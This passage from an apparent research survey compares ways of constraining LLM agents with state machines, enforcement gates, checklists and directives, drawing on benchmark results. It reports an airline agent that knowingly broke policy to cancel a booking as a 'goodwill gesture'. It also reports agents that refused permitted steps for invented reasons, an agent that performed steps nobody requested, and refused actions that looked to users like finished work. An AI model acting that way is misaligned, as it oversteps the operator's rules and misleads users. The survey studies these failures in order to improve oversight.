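| Agent | Transcript | Checklist | Directive | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 235B, no step-by-step reasoning | 38% | 55% | 84% | 98% |
| 235B, with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 80% | 88% | 95% |
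| 35B, no step-by-step reasoning | 25% | 32% | 68% | 98% |

Without step-by-step reasoning, directives helped much more than the checklist did. With reasoning, the differences between neighbouring versions could all be due to chance. On projects with 15 steps and more prerequisites, the checklist did help the reasoning agent, which scored 63% without it, 88% with it, 95% with directives and 93% with enforcement. Enforcement did not improve on directives.

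Enforcement scores high partly because of how the test is designed. A program that has no memory and attempts every request scores 99% with the same gate in place. The result therefore measures how accurately the system tracks the project rather than how well the agent understands it.

The strict scoring also widens some of the gaps. It counts an agent as repeating work even when the agent quotes a completion code while explaining that it will not repeat the work. When Zhang and colleagues excluded such cases, the 235B model's scores without reasoning rose to 50%, 79%, 90% and 98%, and the difference between directives and enforcement was no longer statistically reliable for that model.

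Part of the transcript's weakness came from the brief. An earlier version omitted the rule that each step should happen only once. With that version, DeepSeek V4 Pro, a stronger model, succeeded in 16 of 32 conversations when it used step-by-step reasoning. After the researchers added a sentence stating the rule, it succeeded in all 32. This is a strong counterexample to the claim that text is inherently a poor way to convey a procedure, but it doesn't establish that the model is perfectly reliable, since an agent that succeeds 91% of the time would still have a 5% chance of a perfect score. Without reasoning, DeepSeek improved much less with the added sentence, from 4 successes to 11.

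### Why agents repeat finished work

To find out what goes wrong, the researchers replayed moments where the user mentioned a finished step again, making a single change to each. Without the change, the 235B model repeated the work in 21% of its replies. Most of the repeats they examined did not mention that the step was done. The model checked the prerequisites, found them complete and went ahead, treating the request as new.

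The model's best reminder was the receipt in its own earlier reply. Erasing that reply raised the rate of repeated work from 21% to 79%. Adding the checklist lowered the rate to 10%, and a directive lowered it to 1%.

This may explain why the agent succeeded in 70% of ten-step projects when it kept its own unverified list of finished steps, compared with 55% when it received the accurate checklist. Writing a status down seems to influence the model more than reading it does. But keeping its own list did not reliably stop the agent from repeating steps, since most of the remaining repeats involved steps the list already marked as done.

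Moving a directive from the user's message to the system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of the conversation) reduced success from 84% to 39%. With enforcement, success fell from 98% to 66%, even though the gate had not changed. When the gate refuses a wrong step, it still depends on the agent to carry out the right one.

### What limits enforcement

In 1,280 conversations across ten sets of tests with the 235B model, the enforced agent missed a required step 68 times. In 35 cases the extracted graph wrongly marked the step as blocked. In another 17 the agent refused a permitted step, often for an invented reason, such as a clause that had terminated the project. In the other 16 it wrote the wrong code or work-order number.

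Zhang and colleagues then corrupted the recorded state on 15-step projects. They changed whether steps counted as done and removed prerequisites at random. Success fell from 98% to 72% with an average of 0.8 errors per conversation, to 41% with 1.9, and to 6% with 6.5.

In conversations with a single corruption, wrongly marking a step as done caused failure in all 12 cases, while deleting a prerequisite caused no failures in 16. In most of the damaging cases, the agent obeyed a false message that the work was already done, so the gate had nothing to refuse. This supports the earlier argument that a completion test should err towards "not finished". Rebuilding the list of finished steps from the receipts would have restored the right decision at 409 of the 417 points where corruption had changed it.

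Ordinary changes of wording also caused failures. When another model rephrased the user's requests, the matcher's accuracy fell from 100% to about 98%, which was enough to reduce success from 100% to 78% with enforcement and from 92% to 58% with directives. The transcript and checklist versions did not change significantly. One rephrased request called placing the main equipment order "the major equipment acquisition", and the matcher assigned it to a neighbouring step. The agent interpreted the same words correctly when it read them in the transcript, so the error came from adding the matcher.

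The gate may also allow unwanted actions when the state is correct. In a version of the test with working software tools, the 35B model sometimes responded to a request for a blocked step by carrying out the prerequisites itself and then doing the step. Each action was legal when the agent took it, so the gate allowed it. With this gate, the agent succeeded in 88% of 50 conversations, the same as with directives alone. A stricter gate that also refused any step the user had not requested raised this to 96%, but it relies even more on the matcher.

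Refusals can also mislead the user. In one set of tests with the 35B model, the agent learned of a refusal only at the next turn, and 70 of its 86 refused attempts looked to the user like finished work. When the agent learned of the refusal immediately and could write a new reply, none of its 89 refused attempts looked finished, and success did not fall.

The gate used no more tokens than the plain transcript, even with an upper estimate for the matcher included, because the agent's replies became shorter. The checklist used 34% more on ten-step projects because every turn added another copy of it to the conversation.

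### An airline's rules and a week of reminders

τ²-bench is a public benchmark in which an agent serves simulated customers of an airline, a shop or a phone company. The agent has a written policy and a set of tools, and it passes a task if it leaves the company's database in the right state and tells the customer what it should. Zhang and colleagues had the 235B model derive 16 rules from the airline's policy. A program checked each call that would change the database against them. The 235B agent attempted 50 tasks twice under each version:

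| Version | Tasks passed | Forbidden changes made |
|---|---|---|
| No rules at the tools | 39% | 26 |
| Relevant facts and rules shown | 52% | 4 |
| Warning that the agent can override | 49% | 8 |
| Enforcement | 54% | 0 |

The gate clearly helped, but showing the facts raised the pass rate almost as much, and the pass rates of the three versions with rules do not differ reliably. Those versions do differ in which policy violations remain possible. In one conversation with the overridable warning, the customer said that a colleague had promised a cancellation. The agent acknowledged that the policy did not allow it, then cancelled the booking as a goodwill gesture.

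The same gate made no reliable difference to the 35B model, which passed 73.0% of tasks without it and 75.5% with it. That model rarely tried anything the rules forbade. When the researchers checked recordings of the ungated agents against the rules, they found violations in 7 of 200 conversations with the 35B model, compared with 24 of 100 with the 235B model. The smaller model's typical mistake was to choose the wrong flight or payment method within a permitted action, which eligibility rules cannot detect.

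Enforcement did harm on PM-Bench, a benchmark that tests whether an agent remembers to act at the right moment. The agent lives through a simulated week with 81 scored intentions, each tied to an event, a time or a hidden signal. At each step, it selects the tasks that are now due. The score runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed tasks and false alarms. These are averages over four runs:

| Version | 235B | 35B |
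|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Checklist | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Directive | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Gate based on the matcher's judgement | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| Gate based on recorded status only | 0.72 | 0.66 |

The difficult part here is recognising from a description that a task is due, which a record of finished work cannot show. With the 35B model, the matcher identified little more than a third of the tasks that were due. The gate that relied on it blocked about 22 selections per run, 17 of which were correct. A gate that checked only whether a task was finished or cancelled did no worse than the transcript, but the checklist did better than both gates.

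### Guiding the agent through the whole procedure

A gate that checks only database changes also cannot help with a step that doesn't change the database. *POLICYGUIDE* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) uses a guide that follows the whole conversation. Such a guide might be needed for the phone company's policy in τ²-bench, which requires agents to diagnose a fault, instruct the customer and check the result, in that order. Some of these actions take place on the customer's own phone. By the researchers' count, ordered requirements make up 54% of this policy, compared with less than 5% of each of the other two policies.

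Before any conversation starts, GPT-5.4 turns the policy and the list of tools into a graph. Each node has a written condition for counting as complete. A separate language model, the verifier, then runs before the agent answers each message from the customer:

1. It identifies the customer's open requests and looks up the recorded position of each one in the graph.
2. It moves forward through every node whose condition the conversation or a tool result satisfies.
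3. It stops at the first unmet condition and sends the agent an instruction to deal with it.
4. A program saves the new positions.

A program also blocks the first unauthorised change to the database after each customer message. It lets further attempts through until the next message, so an agent can get past it by repeating the call. Under the definitions used here, the system is mostly guidance with a small amount of enforcement.

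The table gives the share of tasks that a GPT-5.4 agent passed in all four attempts. PolicyGuard is an earlier system that checks only calls that change the database.

| System | Airline | Retail | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guard | 46.0% | 59.6% | 19.3% |
| PolicyGuard | 58.0% | 60.5% | 20.2% |
| PolicyGuide | 62.0% | 61.4% | 61.4% |

Nearly all of the advantage over PolicyGuard is in telecom, where order matters most. The difference in retail is too small to be reliable.

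A further test on 40 telecom tasks separated the effects of the graph and the verifier. With neither, the agent passed 25.0% of tasks in all four attempts. Putting the graph in the agent's prompt raised this only to 32.5%, and adding a verifier with the policy text instead of the graph raised it to 35.0%. With both the graph and the verifier, the agent passed 67.5%. FlowAgent, an earlier workflow controller, reached 35.0% with the same graph. In retail, putting the graph in the agent's prompt lowered its pass rate from 57.5% to 35.0%.

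Kang and colleagues also checked whether agents followed the required procedure, because an agent can reach the correct final database without following it. Two of the researchers separately worked out the required order of events for each telecom task, then agreed on a final version. Without a guard, only 35.4% of successful runs satisfied every check. Across all 160 runs, the agent achieved the right result by the right procedure in 17.5% without a guard, 13.1% with PolicyGuard and 56.2% with PolicyGuide.

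According to a theorem in the paper, even a perfect verifier keeps every run within the procedure only if it checks each action that could be the first departure from it. A verifier that checks only database changes will miss a skipped diagnosis. PolicyGuide's own schedule does not meet this condition either, since the agent can take several actions between two customer messages. Its verifier also caused 10 of the 18 failures that the researchers examined, by prompting the agent too early to transfer the customer. The verifier costs about $0.40 per conversation.

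### Where the findings agree and conflict

On airline tasks, Zhang and colleagues raised the pass rate from 39% to 52% by showing the agent relevant facts and rules, whereas Kang and colleagues put the graph in the agent's prompt and saw almost no change, from 46.0% to 48.0%. The studies used different models and measures, but they also gave the agents different text. Zhang's agent received up-to-date facts about a booking each time it looked one up, while Kang's received the entire procedure once and had to keep track of its own position in it. Both results fit the view that agents benefit most from text about the current step.

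The telecom results seem compatible. Zhang and colleagues did not test their gate on these tasks. They found that their agent made many changes that nobody had requested, but the rules permitted all of them, so a gate would have had nothing to refuse. PolicyGuide made its largest gain on the same tasks by telling the agent what to do next, which is what an agent needs if it skips steps.

*AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) uses one set of rules for both enforcement and training. An expert writes the rules in a form of temporal logic that refers to tool calls and their contents. A program can then score a finished run without using a language model as a judge, or check each call before it takes effect. Blocking forbidden calls with a warning improved compliance for five of seven models but not for the other two, which is further evidence that the benefit of blocking depends on the model.

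The same score can also serve as a training reward. Training with it raised accuracy by 38 percentage points and compliance by 17.5 on types of procedure the model had not practised. The gains held when the tools had unfamiliar names, so the model had not just memorised particular sequences. An engineer could use the rules for training first, then keep the gate to block any remaining violations.

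### Who wrote the graph

Only some of these systems contain an expert's own procedure. People wrote the machines in *StateFlow* and *SOP-Agent*. In *POLICYGUIDE*, a language model derived the graph from a company's policy, and the researchers checked it but did not edit it. In the purchasing tests, the agent's model extracted the graph from the user's brief, and no person checked it.

When the brief listed the prerequisites explicitly, extraction was at least 99.5% accurate per step. It was less reliable for changes during the conversation. When a cancellation altered the prerequisites of other steps, the 235B model recorded the new ones correctly in 81% to 91% of conversations. Replacing the extracted graph with the true one still added at most two successes in 128, because many of these errors never affected a decision.

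Policy documents leave more room for interpretation. The 16 airline rules in Zhang and colleagues' main test blocked none of the 49 correct database changes in the benchmark's reference solutions, but the researchers had already used those solutions to correct the available types of rule. When the model derived a new set of rules from the same document without these corrections, the rules blocked 10 of the 49 changes, mainly because the model interpreted the restrictions on basic-economy tickets more strictly. Few companies would have reference solutions that could expose such a mistake, so someone who knows the policy would have to check the rules before a gate enforced them.

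## When expert constraints fail, and how they are repaired

The airline rules that a language model derived without correction are examples of wrong rules. A gate that enforces a wrong rule blocks correct work every time, however good the agent is.

### Order that the job does not need

A rule that is merely too strict is harder to notice, because the agent still finishes the job, only more slowly. *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations as Probabilistic Automata* (Baert, Leroux and Simoens, 2024) describes a robot that has to build two sub-assemblies and then join them. If its program fixes the order in which it builds them, the robot stands idle when materials for the first are missing, although it could start on the second.

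*Tri-Manual Visuomotor Imitation Learning of Robot Policies* (Zhao, Ba and Zhi, 2026) measures how much time a robot can lose by making movements in an unnecessary order. The robot has three arms, but the person demonstrating the tasks could control only two at once. The recordings therefore showed movements one after another that the robot could make simultaneously, and a policy cloned from them learned to wait at the same points. For instance, while two arms held up a tray, the third stayed idle instead of fetching the towel to wipe it.

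In this case, the unnecessary ordering came from the recording equipment, and a reviewed task graph removed it. For each recording, a vision-language model proposed where the sub-tasks begin and end, which arms each one needs, and which must come before others. One of the researchers then checked the proposal and corrected any errors. A scheduling program looked for the shortest timetable that kept every required order and never assigned an arm two sub-tasks at once. It moved whole segments of the recording but left the movements inside them unchanged.

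For each of six tasks, the researchers trained one policy on the original recordings and another on the rescheduled ones, then ran every policy 25 times. The average time for a successful run fell 42.5%, from 83.1 to 47.8 seconds, while the number of successes hardly changed (126 of 150 with the original recordings, 129 of 150 with the rescheduled ones). They trained each policy only once, but the time fell by at least 31% on every task. The robot does not need the graph after training.

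One of the six tasks also shows how a notation can make a rule too strict. Two arms hold a bag open while the third puts a box of cards in it. The graph required one segment to finish before another began, but the two had overlapped in the recordings. Enforcing the rule made the rescheduled recordings 0.8 seconds longer on average than the originals. The graph's only arrow means "finish A, then start B", so an expert who wants B to start when A is nearly done has to write a rule that is too strict or leave it out. The delay was trivial here, but a gate with the same rule would have blocked an overlap that people had already performed.

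### Why experts leave things out

Knowledge elicitation means putting what an expert knows into a form that other people or programs can use. It is difficult partly because much skill is tacit, meaning people can exercise it without being able to describe it. A state machine around a learned policy avoids some of this difficulty because nobody has to explain how to walk or grip.

The order of work can be partly tacit too. Baert and colleagues say that domain experts find it hard to encode which sub-tasks depend on which others, but the paper does not test this. The difficulty probably arises because someone who always does a job in the same order seldom has to ask whether another order would work. Recorded demonstrations can also fail to show other workable orders. Röfer and colleagues used an existing collection of 16 manipulation tasks with 25 demonstrations each, and for some tasks the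 demonstrations varied too little to reveal the alternatives.

Experts also leave out steps that another person would take for granted. Goecks and colleagues, for example, omitted closing the gate from their list of steps for the animal pen. Rare situations are easy to forget because the expert pictures a normal run while writing. GoUp's designers, for example, evidently did not consider that their agent could get stuck underwater.

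Finding mistakes in a draft is usually easier than writing a complete procedure from scratch. A program can produce the draft from demonstrations, and the expert can then correct it.

### Learning the order from demonstrations

Baert and colleagues learn a probabilistic automaton, which is a state machine with a probability on each transition. Each machine state stands for a set of finished sub-goals. The method works as follows:

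1. An engineer chooses which measurements can define a sub-goal, such as the position of each block.
2. A clustering program finds positions that recur in the demonstrations and discards any that overlap with starting positions. Each remaining cluster becomes a sub-goal, with a centre and a radius.
3. The program turns each demonstration into a list of sub-goals in the order in which the person first reached them.
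4. It creates a starting state in which nothing is finished, then reads the lists one at a time. After each sub-goal, it looks for an existing state with the same set of finished sub-goals. If there is one, it adds a transition to it, and otherwise it creates a new state.
5. It counts how often the demonstrations used each transition, and divides by the total for all transitions out of the same state.
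6. To do the task, the robot follows the most probable transition from its current state, using a separate controller for the movement. If the camera cannot find the object it needs, the program makes a new plan from the other transitions.

The last step keeps the robot from standing idle. In one test, a robot arm had to build two stacks of two blocks. The automaton, learned from nine demonstrations, contained all six valid orders for placing the blocks. When the yellow block was missing, the program replanned twice to work around its absence.

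Suppose ten people demonstrate the pen task. Six choose a site, build the pen and then find animals. The other four find animals first, then choose a site and build the pen. The automaton starts with two transitions, "site" with probability 0.6 and "animals" with probability 0.4. Both routes lead to the same state once all three sub-goals are finished, so the program stores the rest of the task only once. The third valid order (site, animals, pen) is still forbidden, because nobody found animals straight after choosing a site.

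Sharing states can also permit orders that nobody demonstrated. For the two stacks, four well-chosen demonstrations would be enough to produce all six orders, because the robot could begin as one person did and finish as another did. This is useful when only the set of finished sub-goals matters, but if the way the robot reached that set also matters, the automaton may allow a combination that does not work.

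The method counts each sub-goal only once per demonstration, so it cannot represent luring back a cow that has escaped. However, it is faster than an older method based on a general-purpose logic solver, which ran out of time on tasks with more than three sub-goals.

An automaton learned this way still cannot distinguish a requirement from a habit. The TaPeR system of Röfer and colleagues addresses this by also considering which objects the steps involve. Its steps are the moments when a hand or tool gains or releases control of an object. If all *n* demonstrations put step A before step B, the program's initial confidence that A must come first is

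1 − (1/2)ⁿ⁺¹

Suppose three people make a fruit salad, and all of them pick up the apples before the oranges. The formula gives 0.94 for this order. The two steps share no object, so the program multiplies this by 0.05. The result, 0.047, is below the cutoff of 0.2, so the program drops the connection. Picking up an apple and putting it down involve the same apple, so that order keeps its 0.94. Position is a third kind of evidence. If the cutlery always ends up in the same place relative to the plate, the person probably had to put the plate down first.

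The program then turns these probabilities into a precedence graph. It removes improbable arrows, breaks any loops, and prunes arrows that are much weaker than others leading to the same step. It recalculates and repeats this process until the graph stops changing. Finally, it removes arrows that a longer path makes redundant.

Röfer and colleagues tested this on eight new tasks averaging 9.6 steps, using two to seven demonstrations at a time. They scored the arrows in each graph from 0 to 1, penalising both missing and superfluous ones. When the demonstrations favoured similar orders, TaPeR scored 0.92, compared with 0.82 for an older method that treats an order as required until a demonstration breaks it. The older method did better with more than three demonstrations in varied orders, because these had shown most of the alternatives.

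Shared objects are a poor clue to whether an order is required when the reason for it doesn't show in the movements. For example, a hospital may require a nurse to check a patient's record before picking up a drug, but the record and the drug don't have to touch. TaPeR would probably treat this order as a habit and drop it, so someone who knows the rule has to add it. Röfer and colleagues suggest asking people about the parts of a graph to which the program assigns a low probability, but they have not built this yet.

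### Requests outside the procedure

Demonstrations cannot supply a state for a situation they don't contain. *FlowAgent* (Shi, Cai and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that books hospital appointments. Halfway through the booking, the patient asks about a medical condition and then wants to continue. A flat state machine would need a transition from every step to a question state and another back.

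FlowAgent replaces most of these transitions with preconditions. Each tool has a list of the tools the agent must use before it, so the agent must check the hospital before it checks the department. Answering an unrelated question has no preconditions, so the agent can do it at any time. The language model also receives the expert's description of the normal course of the conversation, written in a mix of ordinary language and code.

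Two kinds of controller then check the model's choices. The first lists the unavailable steps for the model before it acts. The second rejects a proposed step if its preconditions do not hold, and the model tries again. If a patient says "just tell me the result" before the agent has booked anything, the second controller stops the agent from announcing a successful booking.

Changes of mind are harder to cover. When a patient switches from hospital A to hospital B, the agent should check the new hospital. But the precondition specifies only the tool, not the hospital, so the earlier check of hospital A would presumably satisfy it. A second check then depends on the model following the written description.

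Shi and colleagues tested three kinds of unexpected behaviour: changing or cancelling a request, skipping or going back over steps, and not answering the agent's questions. One language model played the user and another judged success. The table compares FlowAgent with the best of three agents that had the procedure only in their prompts, all using GPT-4o, a model that newer ones have long since overtaken:

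| Data and type of conversation | Best prompt-only agent | FlowAgent |
|---|---|---|
| In-house, ordinary | 62.5% | 67.7% |
| In-house, with unexpected requests | 18.2% | 32.0% |
| STAR, ordinary | 40.2% | 42.8% |
| STAR, with unexpected requests | 5.2% | 10.2% |
| SGD, ordinary | 34.6% | 32.8% |
| SGD, with unexpected requests | 4.0% | 7.2% |

FlowAgent's advantage is clearest when the user departs from the procedure, but its success still falls by more than half on every dataset. Shi and colleagues call the decline slight, which better describes the drop in their measure of partial progress (from 85% to 75% on the in-house data). In a separate test with unexpected requests, removing the refusals lowered success on the in-house data only from 57.3% to 55.7%, and removing the advance warnings as well lowered it to 43.8%. But on SGD, removing the refusals halved success.

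### Overrides and handovers

Some cases fit no rule, so the agent needs a way to pass them on. In the hospital procedure, the agent transfers the patient to a human representative if the hospital lacks the department the patient wants. But the agent also gets a limited number of attempts at each turn, and if the controllers reject them all, the published algorithm only waits for the patient's next message. A handover to a human would be an obvious addition at that point.

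An override sets a rule aside for a single case. It should belong to a person or a separate program, because an agent that can waive its own rules may do so under pressure, as the airline agent did when it cancelled a booking as a goodwill gesture. *Specifying AI-SDLC Processes* (2026) proposes a language for software development in which a process can specify who may take each step, as well as the order of steps, and keep the roles of producer and reviewer separate.

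Handing over too readily is also a failure, and PolicyGuide's verifier often does it. Engineers can learn from both problems if the program records the machine state and the refused action at every override or handover. Many records at one state suggest a missing transition or an overly strict rule.

### Keeping the procedure current

A procedure can become wrong when the job changes. Preconditions make some changes easy. If the hospital starts to require an insurance check before booking, the expert adds one tool and one precondition, whereas in a machine with explicit transitions the expert would have to reroute every path that leads to booking. But FlowAgent's format stores the order of steps in both the preconditions and the description of the conversation, and the expert has to keep the two consistent.

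Small differences between versions of a procedure can change how an agent behaves. Shi and colleagues print the hospital procedure in both a short and a full form. In the short form, the agent may recommend other hospitals only after using the appointment registration tool. In the full form, it may do so once it has checked the department. A controller that strictly enforced the short form would make the agent attempt a booking at a full hospital before suggesting another.

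The airline tests suggest an easy precaution for a company without reference solutions. Before turning the gate on, it could run each revised set of rules against past work it knows to be correct and review every refusal.

Qi and colleagues propose letting the agent help maintain the procedure. A language model writes or revises a function, and the program adopts it only if it passes the caller's tests. The function then runs as ordinary code, so the correction no longer depends on the model recalling it. The result depends on the tests, and writing them requires the same knowledge of the job as writing the original procedure.

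### Structure that a learner could improve on

Even a correct and current procedure limits an agent to the methods the expert thought of, and Parr and Russell's proof guarantees only the best policy within those limits. *PLOTS* (Mu, Goel and Brunskill, 2019) gives a small measured case in which expert structure helped but the learner could find better structure by itself. The agent had to reproduce a single observed sequence, such as a piano piece or the steps of cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR), in a simulator where the same actions always have the same results.

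The agent keeps the actions that have matched the sequence so far and tries different ones for the next step. One version ignores repetition. Another receives a sketch that lists the sub-tasks in order, which shows where the same actions should work again. A third has no sketch and looks for repeated runs of actions itself. The table gives the average number of attempts each version needed:

| Task | Ignores repetition | Uses the sketch | Finds repetition itself |
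|---|---|---|---|
| Build a raft and reach an island | 137 | 92 | 80 |
| Collect a gem | 44 | 43 | 43 |
| Play the piano | 539 | 405 | 392 |
| Perform CPR | 2,005 | 319 | 286 |

The sketch helped greatly with CPR, but the agent learned slightly faster without it on every task that contained repeated sub-tasks. In the island task, the sketch treats a walk to the forest as one unit, although the walk is mostly the same step repeated. The learner could exploit this smaller pattern. PLOTS does not learn which other orders would work, so it cannot repair an order that is too strict.

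Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, argues much more broadly against building in what experts know. As computing gets cheaper, methods that can use more of it, which he identifies as search and learning, keep improving. Built-in human knowledge helps at first and satisfies the researcher, but progress then levels off, and the hand-built parts can get in the way of methods that could use more computing. In 1997, a chess program based on massive search beat the world champion, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. Sutton finds the same pattern in Go, about 20 years later, and in speech recognition and computer vision.

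Sutton also doubts that experts know how they think. He says researchers built systems to work the way they believed their own minds worked, but that the contents of minds are far too complex to build in this way. If he is right, better elicitation will not help much, because the expert's account is already a simplification.

Some of the evidence on state machines fits this prediction. Enforcement had less of an advantage when the purchasing agents reasoned step by step, and it did worse than a plain checklist in the simulated week of reminders. But Sutton's examples, such as speech recognition, are all problems where only the result counts. Even in chess, where search replaced human strategy, programs still needed the rules to limit the search to legal moves, however much computing they had.

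Qi and colleagues want required steps written in code however strong the model is, and their reply concerns rules of this second kind. They point out that one set of instructions for an agent may contain more than 20 rules, and that beyond some point each new rule competes with the others for the model's attention. Their design leaves room for learning, because the program can ask the model which stage should come next and branch on the answer, as long as the required checks stay in the code.

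A practical test for separating the two cases is whether anyone would still want the step if the agent got the same result without it. A surgeon would want the clips in place before the cut even if a patient happened to survive without them, so the reply to Sutton's argument applies there. Sutton's argument applies to the order of searches in Minecraft, since nobody would insist that a player look for a building site before looking for cows.

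### A test case: software repair

Automated bug fixing is one area where fixed procedures have been measured against agents that choose their own steps. In the SWE-bench benchmark, a system receives a report of a real problem in open-source software, along with the code, and must change the code to fix the problem.

*Agentless* (Xia, Deng and colleagues, 2024) fixes bugs in three fixed phases. A language model does the work within each phase but doesn't decide what happens next. It first narrows the search from files to functions to the lines that need changing, then writes several possible fixes. Finally, the program runs existing tests, along with new ones the model has written to reproduce the bug, and chooses the best fix.

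Xia and colleagues denied the model that choice because an agent could take 30 or 40 turns on one problem, which made its mistakes hard to trace. Agents were also bad at recognising misleading information, so an early error could affect everything that followed. The pipeline fixed 96 of the 300 problems (32%) in a smaller version of the benchmark, at a cost of $0.70 each, and no open-source agent did better at the time.

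The lead did not last. Martinez and Franch (2025), in *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards*, studied 178 entries submitted up to July 2025. These are the best results for three of the systems, with Lite being the set of 300 problems and Verified a set of 500 that people had checked:

| System | Who decides the next step | Lite | Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agentless-1.5 | Fixed pipeline | 40.7% | 50.8% |
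| Nemotron-CORTEXA | Fixed pipeline, with an agent for part of the search | not entered | 68.2% |
| SWE-agent | The agent | 56.7% | 66% |

The free-running SWE-agent had clearly overtaken Agentless, as Sutton would have predicted. Much of its improvement probably came from better language models, since the earliest agents on the leaderboards had peaked at around 20%. The entries in the table do not all use the same model, so the difference between Agentless and SWE-agent does not show how much a fixed order lowers the score. Nemotron-CORTEXA also used a fixed order and solved about 11 more of the 500 problems than SWE-agent, a difference small enough to be chance. The highest score on Verified was 75.2%, from an entry that combined several models. Martinez and Franch found that no architecture was consistently best.

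Other developers moved in the same direction as Nemotron-CORTEXA, or further. The company nFactorial started with a fixed pipeline that scored 25.8% on Verified, then let the agent choose its own path in its next three entries. *One Tool Is Enough* (2025) describes the free-running frameworks SWE-agent and OpenHands as widely adopted, and trains an agent to find the faulty code. Finding the faulty code was the first phase of the Agentless pipeline, so the expert's division of the job remained useful even after the fixed steps within it were dropped.

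The benchmark requires only a working fix, and a system doesn't have to search before it writes. Its results are evidence against enforcing a fixed order to improve performance, but they don't show whether to enforce a step that an organisation demands for other reasons. For example, a company that wants a second person to approve every change would want this even if the programmer never made mistakes.

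### When a constraint is worth writing

An expert constraint is a good choice when people understand the sub-tasks well enough to specify when each one is complete and what must come before it. It helps most when demonstrations are scarce, because a learner is then unlikely to learn the order on its own. When recordings are plentiful, as in the gallbladder work, the expert only needs to write rules for irreversible mistakes.

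How often the agent breaks the rules matters as much. Let *v* be the share of runs in which the agent would commit a violation, and *c* the share of those runs that a gate turns into successes. Let *s* be the share of runs that would succeed without the gate, and *f* the share of those that the gate spoils by refusing correct work. The gate then changes the success rate by

*v* × *c* − *s* × *f*

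In the airline tests, the larger model violated a rule in 24% of conversations and passed 39% of tasks. The smaller one violated a rule in 3.5% and passed 73%. If the gate made a quarter of the violating runs pass and 5% of the passing runs fail, it would raise the larger model's success rate by about four percentage points and lower the smaller model's by nearly three. The gate might still be worth using on the smaller model if a single violation could cause serious harm.

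The program must also be able to detect a violation reliably, since a gate that relies on a poor judge will block correct work.

The procedure should also change slowly compared with the time it takes to revise and check the machine. An airline that changes its refund rules twice a year can test each new version against old bookings. If the rules change every week, the gate will often enforce last week's policy. For rules whose violations the airline can correct afterwards, it may then be better to show the agent the current text instead.

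## Transparency and predictability compared with unconstrained policies

A company may want to constrain its agent with a state machine even if the agent succeeds just as often without one, because people can follow what a constrained agent is doing and rule out some of what it might do next. With an unconstrained policy, they can see only its actions and, if it is a language model, its explanations of them.

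### What a log shows

Suppose the Minecraft agent ends an episode with its pen closed but empty. Its state machine could have written a log like this one, where the scores are a classifier's confidence:

| Time | New machine state | Reason for the transition |
|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | Find a site | Episode started |
| 0:41 | Build the pen | Classifier detected open ground (0.96) |
| 1:52 | Find animals | Building script finished |
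| 2:30 | Lure the animals in | Classifier detected animals in view (0.91) |
| 3:55 | Close the gate | Classifier detected animals inside the pen (0.62) |
| 4:10 | End the episode | Gate script finished |

An engineer can go straight to 3:55, where the score was lowest, and watch a few seconds of video instead of four minutes. If the video shows two cows behind the far fence, which from the gateway look much like cows inside the pen, the engineer knows that the classifier failed and that the machine's rules worked as written. An unconstrained policy would have left a record of 5,000 key presses and mouse movements, with no mark showing where luring ended.

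Before the agent starts, people can also read the state machine to see what the agent cannot do. This agent cannot begin luring until the test for the pen has returned true, and it cannot press Escape until the program has recorded the gate as closed. Both rules concern the program's records, so the agent broke neither.

The log leaves the learned parts opaque. Its entry for luring covers 85 seconds, or 1,700 choices by the policy. If the agent had spent half of that time walking in circles, the log would show only a long stay in one machine state. The classifier's score of 0.62 triggered the transition, but it does not show which part of the image the classifier mistook for cows in a pen.

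From 3:55 on, the log was misleading as well. An operator who saw "close the gate" on a display would have assumed that the animals were inside, whereas someone watching only the video might have noticed the empty pen. This kind of error is likely because animals inside a pen were rare in the images that the KAIROS team labelled. A better display would show the image that triggered the last transition next to the label, so that the operator could check the label against it.

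### Uncertainty about the order of sub-tasks

Entropy is a standard measure of uncertainty, and it can express how hard it is to predict the order in which an agent will work. If order *i* has probability *p*ᵢ, the entropy is

*H* = − sum over *i* of *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

Uncertainty is measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. For *n* equally likely orders, the formula reduces to log₂ *n*. The uncertainty is therefore zero for a machine with one fixed order, at most 1.6 bits for the three orders that the pen graph permits, and at most 9.5 bits for all 720 orders of its six sub-tasks.

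In the pen task, all of the uncertainty is in the first two choices. If the three orders are equally likely, the agent starts with the site two times out of three and with the animals otherwise, so the first choice has 0.92 bits of uncertainty. An agent that starts with the animals has no choices left, but one that starts with the site can then either build or look for animals, which adds one bit in two thirds of runs.

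The order in which an unconstrained agent does each sub-task once has an entropy of at most 9.5 bits, reached when all 720 orders are equally likely. A policy cloned from players who nearly all work in the same order may be far more predictable. If it uses one order in 95% of runs and spreads the other 5% evenly over the remaining 719, its entropy is 0.76 bits, less than half that of a constrained agent that chooses evenly among the three permitted orders. An unconstrained agent could also skip or repeat sub-tasks, which the count of 720 excludes.

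A policy with low entropy can still be unsafe. An agent that presses Escape immediately in one run out of 1,000, and otherwise always follows the same correct order, has an entropy of only 0.011 bits. The graph excludes that early exit, even though it allows more variation among the correct orders.

### How regular unconstrained agents are

Language-model agents are fairly consistent on short tasks. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) gave six models 19 office tasks, such as finding an email, looking up its sender and scheduling a meeting. Each model attempted each task ten times, for 1,140 runs in total. The simulated tools always returned the same output for the same input, so any variation came from the models.

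Yagubyan scored the similarity of two runs by counting the tool calls that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one sequence into the other, dividing by the length of the longer run, and subtracting the result from 1. The score averaged 0.87. Each model averaged between 1.6 and 3.3 different sequences per ten runs. If ten runs contain only two sequences, their observed entropy is at most one bit. The details of the calls, such as search terms, varied more, with an average similarity of 0.69. Even the hard tasks took only about three calls, which leaves little room for variation, so the results may not carry over to long tasks.

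Agents that behaved more consistently also succeeded more often. When a model's similarity score on a task was at least 0.90, it succeeded in 90.2% of runs, compared with 61.2% when the score was lower. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, found the same pattern in 8,000 runs, with four models each answering 200 questions ten times using a search tool. Accuracy ranged across models from 82% to 87% on questions where the model used at most two different sequences of actions, and from 41% to 65% where it used four or more. Part of this gap arises because hard questions produce both more variation and more errors.

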